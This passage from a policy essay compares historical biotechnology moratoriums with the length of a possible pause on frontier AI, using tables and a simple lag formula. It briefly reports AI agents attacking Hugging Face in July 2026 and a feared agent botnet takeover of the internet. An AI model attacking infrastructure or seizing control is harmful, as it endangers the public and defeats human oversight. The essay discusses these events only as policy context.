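It's less clear that the board needed a halt to do its work. The halt did not delay Harvard, whose new laboratories would not be ready until May or June 1977, but MIT had some P3 laboratories ready and had to wait. Still, the halt gave the board a date to work towards, and it gave the universities more reason to cooperate, because the board could help get the halt lifted. The council, which had split 5 to 4 over the halt, also agreed unanimously on the rules.

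The Economist's *One city's concern* called the episode "seven months of delays", but it does not seem to have harmed the local industry. In *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), the historian Robin Scheffler argues that local regulation enabled commercial biotechnology in greater Boston, which now has the world's densest cluster of such companies. The city also kept supervising the industry. When a technician at the biotechnology firm Biogen poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink in 1982, city officials put pointed questions to the company's president, who took samples from the sewers himself.

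The rules did hinder some research. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard needed a P4 laboratory for an experiment with the human insulin gene in 1978, and had to travel to England to use one. The board considered whether the research was safe for Cambridge, not whether anyone should pursue genetic engineering or who should profit from it, so the seven months are no guide to how long those questions would have taken.

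### Federal money for IVF research

In 1975 the US health department began requiring an ethics advisory board to review any IVF research before the department could fund it. The department did not set up the board until 1978. That May, the board agreed to consider a grant application the department had received in 1977. After Louise Brown's birth that summer, the health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked the board to consider IVF in general.

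The Ethics Advisory Board held eleven public hearings around the country and received more than 2,000 letters and other submissions. Its report, *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), came out eight months after Califano's request. The Guttmacher Institute reports that the board approved IVF research as a permissible use of federal funds. The United States therefore had an answer from a national inquiry five years before Britain did.

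The department disbanded the board in 1980. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Biomedical Ethics in U.S. Public Policy* (1993), policymakers confused the board with a new presidential commission on medical ethics, and Congress persuaded the department to divert the board's money to the commission. But the commission was meant to lead a national debate, not review grants. The review rule stayed in force with nobody to carry out the reviews, so the department could not fund any IVF research. Knowing this, researchers held back more than 100 applications between 1980 and 1987.

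In 1988 the department promised to restore the board and published a draft charter. Nearly 200 people and organisations commented on it, most of them favourably, but nobody signed the revised charter before President Reagan left office. His successor did not restore the board either. Representative Ted Weiss called the situation a "Catch-22" and blamed it for the disappointing success rates of IVF treatment, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989).

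Congress ended the halt in June 1993 by removing the review rule, but this did little to restore federal funding. Applications started to arrive that summer, but the NIH did not want to fund them without guidelines and set up another panel, as BioWorld reported. In December 1994 President Clinton refused to fund research that created embryos for study. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos.

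In this case the halt replaced deliberation. The board had finished its work before the halt began, and for most of the next thirteen years no federal body was responsible for settling the question. IVF research continued during the halt because private clinics paid for it. The rules attached to federal grants did not apply to those clinics, so the government lost influence over the work by refusing to fund it.

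Opponents of embryo research can reply that the halt at least kept taxpayers from funding something many of them thought was wrong. That is a legitimate aim, but neither Congress nor the department ever openly gave it as the reason for disbanding the board. The 1996 law suggests that opponents might have won an open vote earlier.

### New Zealand's two moratoriums

The New Zealand government announced a Royal Commission on genetic modification in April 2000 and gave it a year. Officials explained in New Zealand Government's *Royal Commision Into GM* (2000) that new developments might overtake a longer inquiry. Companies and researchers agreed not to apply for most field tests or releases of modified organisms while the commission worked, but laboratory research continued. The agreement was due to run from 14 June 2000 to 31 August 2001, according to New Zealand Gazette's *Voluntary moratorium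 discussed between government and persons involved, gm organisms*. It had no legal force, but the government could legislate if anyone broke it. Ministers could grant exemptions, for example for medical trials or where delay would undermine a large investment.

The commission consulted far more widely than the Cambridge board had. The Ministry for the Environment's *Royal Commission on Genetic Modification* lists fifteen public meetings, 28 workshops with Māori, a telephone survey and twelve weeks of formal hearings. The commission received more than 10,000 submissions. It reported on 27 July 2001, almost two months late, and the biotechnology industry's association offered to continue the halt until 31 October so that the government could consider the report (New Zealand Government, *Voluntary GM moratorium extended*, 2001).

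The commission rejected both unrestricted use of genetic modification and a country free of it. It thought the existing regulations were basically sound and recommended proceeding with caution. The government was more cautious than the commission about commercial releases. It allowed field tests to resume under stricter conditions, but proposed a two-year ban on most applications for release. The New Zealand Government's *Summary of key Government decisions* (2001) listed the work planned for those two years, including amending the law, creating a bioethics council and studying the economic effects of modified crops.

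Parliament passed the ban in May 2002 and backdated it to October 2001. New Zealand Parliament's *Hazardous Substances and New Organisms (Genetically Modified Organisms) Amendment Act 2002* (2002) set the ban to expire on 29 October 2003. New rules took effect as it expired, giving the regulator powers to attach conditions to a release, such as making growers remove the flowers from modified plants. By then the government had also paid for more than NZ$7 million of research, according to the Ministry for the Environment's *Genetic Modification* (2003).

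This halt helped deliberation more clearly than the others, because ministers had a list of work and a deadline. The ban was arguably unnecessary, since the regulator could already reject any application and could have kept judging them one by one while Parliament amended the law. Supporters would answer that a modified plant may be impossible to recall once it has spread. The ban probably did little harm, since nobody was growing modified crops commercially in New Zealand when it ended.

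Fickling (2003), in *New Zealand to allow trials of GM crops as two-year ban ends*, reported that two-thirds of residents wanted the ban extended. The government let it expire anyway. The fixed end date kept the work on schedule, but it also let ministers end the ban against the wishes of most of the people they had consulted.

### Before and after the inquiry

Seven of the halts can be divided into the periods before and after the relevant inquiry, board or conference finished. New Zealand's two moratoriums appear as one halt in the table.

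| Halt | Time before the inquiry finished | Time afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | 7 months | None |
| Fetal research, United States | 10 months | None |
| Cambridge | 5½ months | 1½ months |
| New Zealand | 13 months | 27 months |
| Gain-of-function funding, United States | 19 months | 19 months |
| Fetal tissue funding, United States | 9 months | 4 years 1 month |
| IVF funding, United States | None, since the board had already reported | About 13 years |

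Each of these inquiries finished within nineteen months of the start of the halt. The longest halts were long because of what happened after the inquiry. New Zealand spent that time on new rules and research. American officials spent some of theirs writing a policy on gain-of-function research, but a change of president interrupted that work. In the fetal tissue case, officials had a clear recommendation and did not act on it.

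That case began when the NIH asked whether it could fund transplants of fetal tissue into people with Parkinson's disease. A senior health official suspended funding in March 1988 and asked for an expert panel. In December the panel voted 17 to 4 that the research was acceptable with safeguards. The NIH director and his advisory committee agreed, but in November 1989 the health secretary extended the halt indefinitely. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the process had worked but that the official who asked for advice had ignored it. After President Clinton lifted the halt in January 1993, Congress passed the *National Institutes of Health Revitalization Act of 1993*, which made the panel's report, by then more than four years old, count as ethical approval.

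### Planned lengths and deadlines

Of the five halts planned for a set length of time, only New Zealand's statutory ban ended on schedule. New Zealand's voluntary moratorium overran by two months. The Cambridge halt lasted more than twice as long as planned, the bird flu halt lasted six times as long, and the Swiss ban has already lasted four times as long.

The two shortest halts were both planned to be far too short. Three months was not enough in Cambridge, partly because the city took the first month to choose the board. The flu researchers announced their 60-day halt to give governments and other organisations time to discuss the work, but they could not control how fast governments moved. Any inquiry has to find members, gather evidence and report to someone, which takes some months even for a small question. A very short halt can be useful for arranging a longer one, but it is probably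 too short for a public inquiry.

Setting an end date for a halt does not require the people deliberating to reach a decision by then. Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing modified crops in 2005. A national research programme reported in 2012 that it had found no particular risk to health or the environment from such crops, but parliament extended the ban that year and has extended it since. No rule obliged parliament to decide for or against the crops, so postponing the decision was always the easier choice. The European Union's halt had no inquiry or end date. It ended after the EU passed new laws and the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization.

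The American halt on fetal research had firmer rules for reaching a decision. Congress created a national commission in July 1974 and required it to report on the subject within four months of all its members taking office. The commission reported in May 1975, and the health department had turned its recommendations into regulations by July. The Office of Technology Assessment attributes this "startling speed" to a clause that made the health secretary either accept the recommendations or publish reasons for rejecting them.

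Fetal research, fetal tissue transplants and IVF research are useful to compare because all three involved the same department and the politics of abortion. Funding stopped for ten months for fetal research, almost five years for fetal tissue transplants and about thirteen years for IVF research. The fetal research commission had a deadline, and the department had to respond to its recommendations. The tissue panel reported promptly, but nobody had to act on its advice. The board responsible for IVF research no longer existed.

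Deadlines don't explain all of the difference. Presidents who opposed abortion controlled the department from 1981 to 1993, and a secretary determined to refuse could have published his reasons and kept refusing. Politicians may also accept a deadline more readily when they expect to agree. Even the clause that worked well in 1975 lost its force once the commission closed, and the department ignored it for some later reports.

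A deadline can also pass before deliberation has properly begun. In 1985 Congress created a Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee to study subjects including fetal research. Party leaders took nearly a year to appoint the members of Congress who would oversee it, and those members took another two and a half years to appoint the committee. It first met less than a week before its authority was due to expire. Congress extended it for a year, but the members overseeing it were divided over abortion and could not agree on a chairman for their own board. The committee closed without issuing a report.

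Who benefits from delay may matter as much as any end date. In Cambridge the universities wanted the halt to end, so they had good reason to help the board finish. In the IVF case, opponents of the research got what they wanted as long as nobody acted. A halt with no end date favors people who want the work to stay stopped, and they have little reason to hurry the deliberation. An expiry date favors developers, who can simply wait. In New Zealand, opponents of genetic modification lost their ban when it expired, even though they had not lost a vote.

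### Germline editing

Scientists have never agreed on a formal halt to clinical germline editing, in which a doctor would use an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. At an international summit in December 2015, the organisers said clinical use would be irresponsible until it was safe and there was broad agreement in society. They set no date and assigned no institution to decide when those conditions had been met. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whom he had edited as embryos.

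In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Paul Berg, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on clinical uses of human germline editing. They suggested that every country forbid these uses for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that a country could allow a particular use if it first gave public notice, spent about two years discussing the proposal internationally, and found broad agreement among its own people. Research that did not lead to a pregnancy could continue throughout.

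Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of the editing technique, preferred strict regulation to a moratorium, which she thought would have no definite end and offer no path to responsible use. The *Nature* proposal partly addressed that objection by setting a fixed period, but the Swiss ban gives reason to doubt that such a period would stay fixed. Supporters of a moratorium thought a vague norm had already failed. But He Jiankui had also broken existing Chinese rules, and a court in China sent him to prison in December 2019, so a formal moratorium might not have stopped him.

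The germline editing case is a warning about long halts without enforcement. The norm against such editing had to hold indefinitely in every fertility clinic with the necessary skills, whereas the recombinant DNA halt of 1974 asked a small group of biologists to postpone a few experiments and had to last seven months, until a conference already being organised.

### How much work the halts stopped

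Most of these halts were narrow. Biologists in Cambridge could continue less hazardous experiments, and biologists elsewhere could do any experiment the federal guidelines allowed. New Zealand's laboratories stayed open. The American funding halts did not stop privately funded work, and the gain-of-function pause applied only to certain studies of influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Swiss farmers could not grow modified crops commercially, but scientists could still test them in the field.

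A frontier AI pause would leave existing models in use and let companies train smaller ones. It would be narrow in that respect, like the Cambridge halt, which covered only the riskier experiments. But most molecular biologists in 1976 did not need a P3 laboratory, while the leading AI companies depend on each new model to keep their customers and attract investment. A closer equivalent would have been a ban on all gene cloning in both company and university laboratories, which no government in the table imposed.

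Recombinant DNA research had hardly any industry behind it in 1974, and modified crops were a small business in New Zealand and Switzerland. The halts that most overran their planned length mostly hurt people with little power to end them, such as infertile couples and the scientists who wanted to help them. AI companies, by contrast, could afford to fight an extension. The biotechnology halts were more often too long than too short, but the greater danger with AI may be that a pause ends before deliberation is finished.

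## What range of pause lengths the record supports

The time people would need to deliberate during a halt to frontier AI development depends on what they want to finish. In the biotechnology cases, interim rules, inquiry reports and statutes took very different lengths of time.

### Choosing a milestone

Interim rules took from about five months to two years, and inquiries took from five and a half months to two years and seven months. Statutes took from three months, for the American drug law of 1962, to twelve years and three months, for the British Act on embryo research.

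Someone who mainly wants safer AI companies could let the pause end once interim rules are in place. Amodei favours such rules while legislators work on permanent ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that "passing laws can take time", so companies should set standards together in the meantime. But companies that agree on standards have not consulted anybody else, and a pause for democratic deliberation needs at least a public inquiry. Because an inquiry can only advise, anyone who thinks elected representatives should decide whether companies may build more powerful systems has to wait for a statute. Statutes varied more in how long they took than interim rules or inquiries did.

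### What five laws can show

Five statutes in the record have both a start date and an end date. They took three months, one year, three years and seven months, six years, and twelve years and three months. The average is about four years and seven months, but the five cases vary too much for it to be a good guide to another case.

Suppose an AI statute is exchangeable with these five, which means that before anyone knows how long each takes, all six are equally likely to be the slowest and equally likely to be the quickest. The AI statute then has a one-in-six chance of being the slowest and the same chance of being the quickest, so it has a one-in-three chance of falling outside the range from three months to twelve years. With *n* past cases, each of the two chances is 1/(*n* + 1), so a researcher would need nineteen past cases for a new one to have a nine-in-ten chance of falling within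 their range.

These five laws leave out the American bills on recombinant DNA, which never passed. Statisticians call such a case censored, because the wait has lasted more than fifty years so far and its final length is unknown. Adding it makes six past cases, one with a longer wait than the British Act. The AI statute will then take longer than the British Act if it is the slowest or second slowest of seven, which has a 29 per cent chance. Including the American case raises that chance by more than half.

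The five laws come from only three countries, so they are not independent either. If each country counts as one case, the chance that a new country takes longer than all three is one in four.

Fame also distorts the sample and can make pauses look longer than they usually were. Suppose a country settled the law on thirty technologies, ten of them in one year, ten in four years and ten in ten years. The average would be five years. If historians wrote about all the ten-year disputes, half of the four-year ones and one of the one-year ones, a reader who averaged those cases would get more than seven and a half years. The sample can also be biased toward shorter pauses, because a technology that never got a law has no statute for historians to write about. The direction of the overall bias is unclear, which is another reason to distrust any precise figure.

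### From a lag to a pause

Deliberation requires a halt of *R* − *T* years, where *R* is how long the remaining deliberation would take at its normal pace and *T* is the time available if developers work at full speed. If *T* is at least *R*, no halt is needed.

Suppose Congress needs three more years to pass a law and developers are one year from a dangerous system. If developers stop for two years and then work normally for one, they finish the system just as Congress finishes the law. They could instead slow down. At a fraction *s* of their normal speed, *T* years of work takes *T*/*s* years. If Congress needs *R* years, developers have to cut their speed to *T*/*R* of normal, or one-third in this example, to finish no sooner than Congress.

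The table shows the halt, or the equivalent slowdown, for other values.

| Deliberation remaining | 6 months available | 1 year available | 2 years available | 4 years available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months, or half speed | None | None | None |
| 2 years | 1½ years, or a quarter speed | 1 year, or half speed | None | None |
| 3 years | 2½ years, or one-sixth speed | 2 years, or one-third speed | 1 year, or two-thirds speed | None |
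| 6 years | 5½ years, or one-twelfth speed | 5 years, or one-sixth speed | 4 years, or one-third speed | 2 years, or two-thirds speed |

A one-year error in either number changes the length of the pause by up to a year. Forecasters disagree about *T* by far more than that, and much of the disagreement over how long to pause is therefore about when dangerous systems will arrive.

The formula gives the length of the halt but not when it should start. *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviews a debate about pausing AI among people who all considered AI dangerous. Some favoured what it calls a "surgical pause", just before dangerous AI arrives, because alignment researchers learn more from advanced models than from primitive ones. A legislature would also have better evidence then. But the plan only works if people know when that point is. If they expect a dangerous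 system in a year and plan to halt development after ten months, the system could arrive after six months, before the halt begins. An immediate halt avoids this risk but leaves everyone studying weaker models.

### When AI's clock started

People who quote a total lag usually subtract the years already passed. For AI, that requires choosing when the lag began. It could defensibly start in spring 2018, when a House of Lords committee recommended following Warnock's example, in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, or in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The table shows how much of three lags would remain in December 2026.

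| Total lag | Counted from spring 2018 | Counted from November 2022 | Counted from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Overdue | Overdue | 1 year 7 months |
| 6 years | Overdue | 2 years | 5 years 7 months |
| 12 years 3 months | 3 years 7 months | 8 years 3 months | 11 years 10 months |

If one year is available, the British lag would justify a pause of about two and a half years using the earliest date and almost eleven years using the latest. The length of pause the record supports therefore depends on the choice of date, which has nothing to do with biotechnology.

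Subtracting elapsed years from an average is also a mistake, because people should usually expect a longer wait when a process is already late. ChatGPT has been public for four years and the United States still has no frontier AI statute, so the lag is already longer than it was for three of the five statutes. Only the two longest remain possible models. At the four-year point, they had two years and a little over eight years left, an average of about five. Subtracting four years from the average for all five statutes, four years and seven months, would give only about seven months.

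All of this predicts how long a law will take, whereas *R* should count only the deliberation still needed. Elapsed time reduces *R* only if somebody used it to deliberate. Britain held no Warnock-style inquiry in the years after 2018, because the Lords committee's recommendation led to nothing, so those years don't reduce *R*. The ten months that the US House spent on its AI task force do, whichever event the pause is measured from, as long as the task force's findings are still useful. Some may not be, since it reported nineteen months before the attack on Hugging Face.

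### How a halt can lengthen itself

The formula assumes that people deliberate as quickly during a halt as they would without one. They may deliberate more slowly, because a halt would probably mean fewer incidents to keep Congress interested.

If deliberation during the halt runs at *d* times its normal pace, the halt has to last (*R* − *T*)/*d*. In the example with three years of deliberation left and one year available, the halt would have to last four years instead of two if deliberation ran at half its normal pace. If the halt still lasted only two years, Congress would do one year's work during it and another after development resumed, leaving it a year short. A halt can also speed deliberation up, as it may have done in Cambridge. At one and a half times the normal pace, sixteen months would be enough.

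Slowing down may avoid some of this problem because new models would keep the subject in the news, but they would also keep interrupting the deliberation.

A halt may also shorten the time available after it ends. *Pause For Thought* explains this worry, known as compute overhang. Chips keep getting better during a halt even if nobody may train larger models on them, so companies can make a sudden jump when it ends. If they quickly recover a quarter of the progress they missed, a two-year halt leaves only six months before the dangerous system arrives, instead of a year. The halt would have to last about two years and eight months to give Congress its three years. It would never have to exceed three years, however much progress companies recovered, because Congress would have finished by then. Overhang can therefore add at most *T* to the halt, while slack deliberation can add any amount.

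### The estimate

The best evidence on the time needed for a statute comes from Britain and West Germany, where inquiries, consultation, drafting and passage took about four years of identifiable work after the government or parliament set up an inquiry. Congress may need less time because the House has already held an inquiry. The work after the inquiry took 22 months in Britain and 17 in West Germany, if the two years of talks between West German ministries, companies and states count as waiting rather than work.

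| Milestone | Time needed | Halt with 6 months available | Halt with 1 year available | Halt with 2 years available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim rules | 5 months to 2 years | None to 1½ years | None to 1 year | None |
| Report of a new inquiry | 5½ months to 2 years 7 months | None to 2 years 1 month | None to 1 year 7 months | None to 7 months |
| Statute that builds on the House inquiry | 17 to 22 months | 11 to 16 months | 5 to 10 months | None |
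| Statute after a new inquiry | About 4 years | About 3½ years | About 3 years | About 2 years |

If dangerous systems are about a year away, the record supports anything from no pause to a pause of about three years. The upper end applies if a society wants a statute and has to start again with an inquiry. If those systems are four or more years away, the need to deliberate does not by itself justify a pause. The record gives little support for a planned ten-year pause, because nothing formal happened during more than half of the British lag.

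Most of these figures are uncertain. The four-year figure comes from only two countries, and by the 1/(*n* + 1) rule there is a one-in-three chance that a new case needs longer than both. AI's breadth could raise the figure, unless Congress considers only how companies train the largest models. The figures for interim rules and inquiries show how long the work took, which probably includes some waiting, but they may be too low for AI if the biologists consulted too few people.

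A real legislature may well take six or eight years to do three years of necessary work. But the extra years would come from its own delays, which a government could try to reduce, for example by guaranteeing a vote.

The estimate also doesn't address who could maintain such a pause. A country acting alone can delay a dangerous system only for as long as its lead lasts, and the average American lead of seven months would cover little more than the lower end of the range.

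### The six months of 2023

The open letter of March 2023 asked for a halt of at least six months. *Pause For Thought* reports that the debate's organisers could not find anyone to argue for it, though many participants had signed the letter as a compromise between other positions. Most people thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next large training runs anyway, so a halt that short would have stopped very little. Afterwards everyone would be roughly where they started, except that foreign rivals would have caught up a little and better chips would be available.

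Amodei had a different objection, that nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. That is a good reason to have delayed alignment research, but a legislature could have used the time to hold an inquiry.

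In hindsight, six months was a defensible figure for lawmaking. If the attack on Hugging Face marks the arrival of dangerous systems, lawmakers had about three years and four months from March 2023. A statute that needed almost four years would have required a halt of six to eight months. The match is a coincidence, since nobody could have known the date of the attack, and it assumes that Congress started work at once and lost no time. A six-month halt that began with the letter would have ended in September 2023, before European negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December and the House set up its task force in February 2024.

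Six months was reasonable for the safety protocols proposed in the letter, since Britain set up voluntary licensing in less time. But it was much too short for a new public inquiry on the scale of Warnock's, unless the inquiry continued after development resumed.

### An extra year or two

Amodei's hope for "an extra year or two" fits the estimate fairly well. In September 2026 he worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. An extra year or two would give society eighteen months to three years. In that time, Congress could finish a law that built on the House inquiry, or hold a new inquiry in all but the worst case. At the British or German pace, it would not have time for both a new inquiry and a statute.

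His figure fits the biotechnology record, but the record is not evidence for it. He wants the time mainly for alignment research, and how long that takes has nothing to do with how long Parliament spent deliberating about embryos. If researchers solved their problem in six months, his main reason for slowing down would be gone even if Congress were still holding hearings, and if they needed five years, passing a law in two would not make it safe to resume.

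On 30 November 2026 Amodei published a second essay with more specific measures. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to improve future models, a process called recursive self-improvement. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he thinks even a short delay is enough to stop a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

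Olle Häggström (2026), a mathematician who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, calculates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that waiting 14 days per model generation would gain only 84 days. He supposes that six more generations separate today's AI from one that nobody can control. Even 84 days is generous to Anthropic, because he assumes that no progress happens during the waits, whereas the company's staff could carry on working with older models.

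By the same calculation, six waits of 60 to 90 days under the proposed law would add 12 to 18 months, close to the lower half of Amodei's year or two. With waits of 14 days, Anthropic would need 26 generations to gain one year.

A waiting period after each model slows a company more the more often it finishes models. If a company finishes one every *m* months and then stops work for *w* months, its speed falls to *m*/(*m* + *w*) of what it was. For a company that finishes a model every four months, a 14-day wait reduces its speed to about 90 per cent, and a 90-day wait to a little under 60 per cent. If Congress needs three more years to deliberate but would have only one at the company's former speed, the company would have to slow to one-third of that speed by waiting eight months after every model.

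Anthropic has also put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that the company moved staff to security work in that time and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Anthropic decides for itself when it has done enough, and it will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress by January. The work produced a measurable result, but a delay of this length is far too short for any of the milestones in the biotechnology record.

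Häggström complains that Amodei offers 14 days while recommending 60 to 90. The complaint is fair, since Anthropic will not adopt the longer period unless its competitors do. But the two men are also judging the wait by different standards. Fourteen days may help keep people involved in building each new model, but it is negligible as time for democratic deliberation, and Amodei does not offer it for that purpose.

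### A pause until a department is ready

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would tie a pause to a condition instead of a date. Companies would have to stop developing advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, created by the bill, was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence.

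The pause would cover systems that took at least 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems during the pause, or deploy any they had not yet released. Read literally, this might stop a company from retraining an existing model to remove a dangerous flaw.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, adds that the department must also have a process for reviewing models. It gives no deadline for any of this. The work could take a long time, since American workplace safety standards took more than seven years on average. A new department might work faster with a whole industry waiting for it, but it would have to hire staff before it could write much.

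The length of the pause would depend heavily on who ran the department. Officials who were content with the halt in IVF research could prolong it by leaving a review board empty. Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, so his administration would have the opposite incentive, and could end the pause within months by staffing the department quickly and adopting weak rules. A president who disliked AI could keep the pause going for years by leaving posts vacant. "Fully staffed" is also an odd condition, because a department can fill its posts before it has decided anything.

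A pause imposed by statute also comes too late to help legislators deliberate about that statute. Congress would settle the largest question when it passed the bill, which would ban superintelligence for good. The pause would then give the department time to work out detailed rules. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that the bill faced long odds in a Republican Congress. The incoming Democratic majorities are friendlier, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1", but the bill would still need Republican votes in the Senate.

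One way around the timing problem is to pass a short law that halts the work and then deliberate on a longer one. Sanders proposed something similar in the U.S. Senate in March. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. Companies could still train models in existing data centres, so this would be a slowdown at most. The moratorium would last until the second law passed, and statutes in the record took as little as three months to pass, while some never passed. Anyone who wanted the moratorium to continue could block the second law, which usually takes only 41 votes in the Senate.

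A condition can come with a deadline. A 2025 bill in the U.S. Senate would forbid companies to deploy advanced AI systems without meeting its requirements, with fines of at least $1 million a day, and would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up an evaluation programme. That is much faster than the inquiries and most of the interim rules in biotechnology. It seems feasible for a programme that a law has already described, but officials often miss such deadlines, and a deadline matters only if missing it has consequences.

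### Pauses with no end date

Some people want development to stop until researchers know how to make powerful AI safe, however long that takes. For them, the biotechnology lags hardly matter, because the pause should end with a scientific result. But nobody has agreed on what would count as that result. If developers have to prove beyond doubt that a system will never deceive anyone, they may never succeed, and the pause would become a permanent ban that nobody voted for.

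Matthew Barnett, a participant in the 2023 debate, objected that a pause might last far longer than its supporters intended. *Pause For Thought* reports his examples of temporary halts that became lasting bans, including the ban on above-ground nuclear tests, and of regulators so strict that almost nobody built nuclear power stations for decades. He thought an indefinite AI pause would either collapse, with a sudden jump in capabilities as companies used the chips they had accumulated, or require increasingly harsh international enforcement. He considered this a strong argument against most kinds of pause, although he was willing to consider licensing.

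Several of the biotechnology halts ran well past their planned length, which supports the first half of Barnett's argument. They give less support to the second half. Switzerland has kept its ban on modified crops for 21 years without a police state, because a field of maize is easy to find and few Swiss farmers had much to gain from growing it. Training a frontier model also takes a large building full of chips, so inspectors could find it for now. But a country that broke an AI pause could gain far more than a farmer could from growing modified maize, and computing gets cheaper every year, so Barnett's argument becomes stronger the longer a pause lasts.

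*Pause For Thought* argues that a pause is unlikely to last forever, because people will eventually be able to train powerful AI on ordinary computers. It estimates that even drastic limits on computing would delay advanced AI only from about 2040 to 2070. But even a temporary pause would be a bad outcome if it continued for twenty years after it had served its purpose and then collapsed.

Long pauses do harm that the formula leaves out. Amodei says that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, people will die in each year of delay whom AI could have saved. People who think AI might kill everyone can accept those deaths and still want a long pause, but they should count them. People who want time only for lawmaking have a weaker case for pausing years longer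 than the lawmaking takes.

### Fixed terms, conditions and renewals

A fixed term is easy to understand and lets companies plan, but it requires a good guess of how long deliberation will take. Suppose one year is available without a halt, and the remaining deliberation is equally likely to take two, three or five years. The halt would then need to last one, two or four years. A fixed two-year halt would be a year too long in the first case, right in the second and two years too short in the third. Errors of that size are normal when estimates are as uncertain as those from biotechnology.

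A conditional pause would last exactly as long as necessary in all three cases if the condition described the work people wanted to finish. "Until a law is in force" is a fairly clear condition, but "until AI is safe" is unclear, and "until the public has had its say" would let anyone dispute when the pause should end. Even a clear condition gives supporters of the pause a reason to obstruct the work and companies a reason to rush it.

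Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei would have the law set safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models further. Such a threshold is also a condition, but it applies to one company's model at a time. A company that failed to meet it would have to wait while others carried on, so there would be no single date or vote for the whole industry. The thresholds would not reserve time for deliberation, since a company that met them could proceed while Congress was still debating.

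Renewable terms fall between the two. A legislature could halt development for a year, then vote on whether to continue the halt once it knew more about *R* and *T*. But supporters would have to win every vote. If they have a 70 per cent chance of winning each one, independently of the others, a halt that needs three renewals has only a 34 per cent chance of lasting long enough. In the US Senate, where 41 members can usually block a renewal, the chance could be lower. Reversing the rule, so that the pause continues unless a majority ends it, would give the blocking advantage to the pause's supporters.

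The rules for ending a pause therefore matter at least as much as its planned length. A workable law could end the halt when the new rules took effect or after one year, whichever came first, and guarantee a simple majority vote on an extension if the rules were late. Two one-year extensions would bring the pause to three years, the upper end of the estimate for when dangerous systems are a year away. Anyone who wanted a fourth year would have to explain to the legislature what was still unsettled. The law could also require ministers or agency heads to accept an inquiry's recommendations or publish their reasons for refusing, as the American law on fetal research did in 1974.
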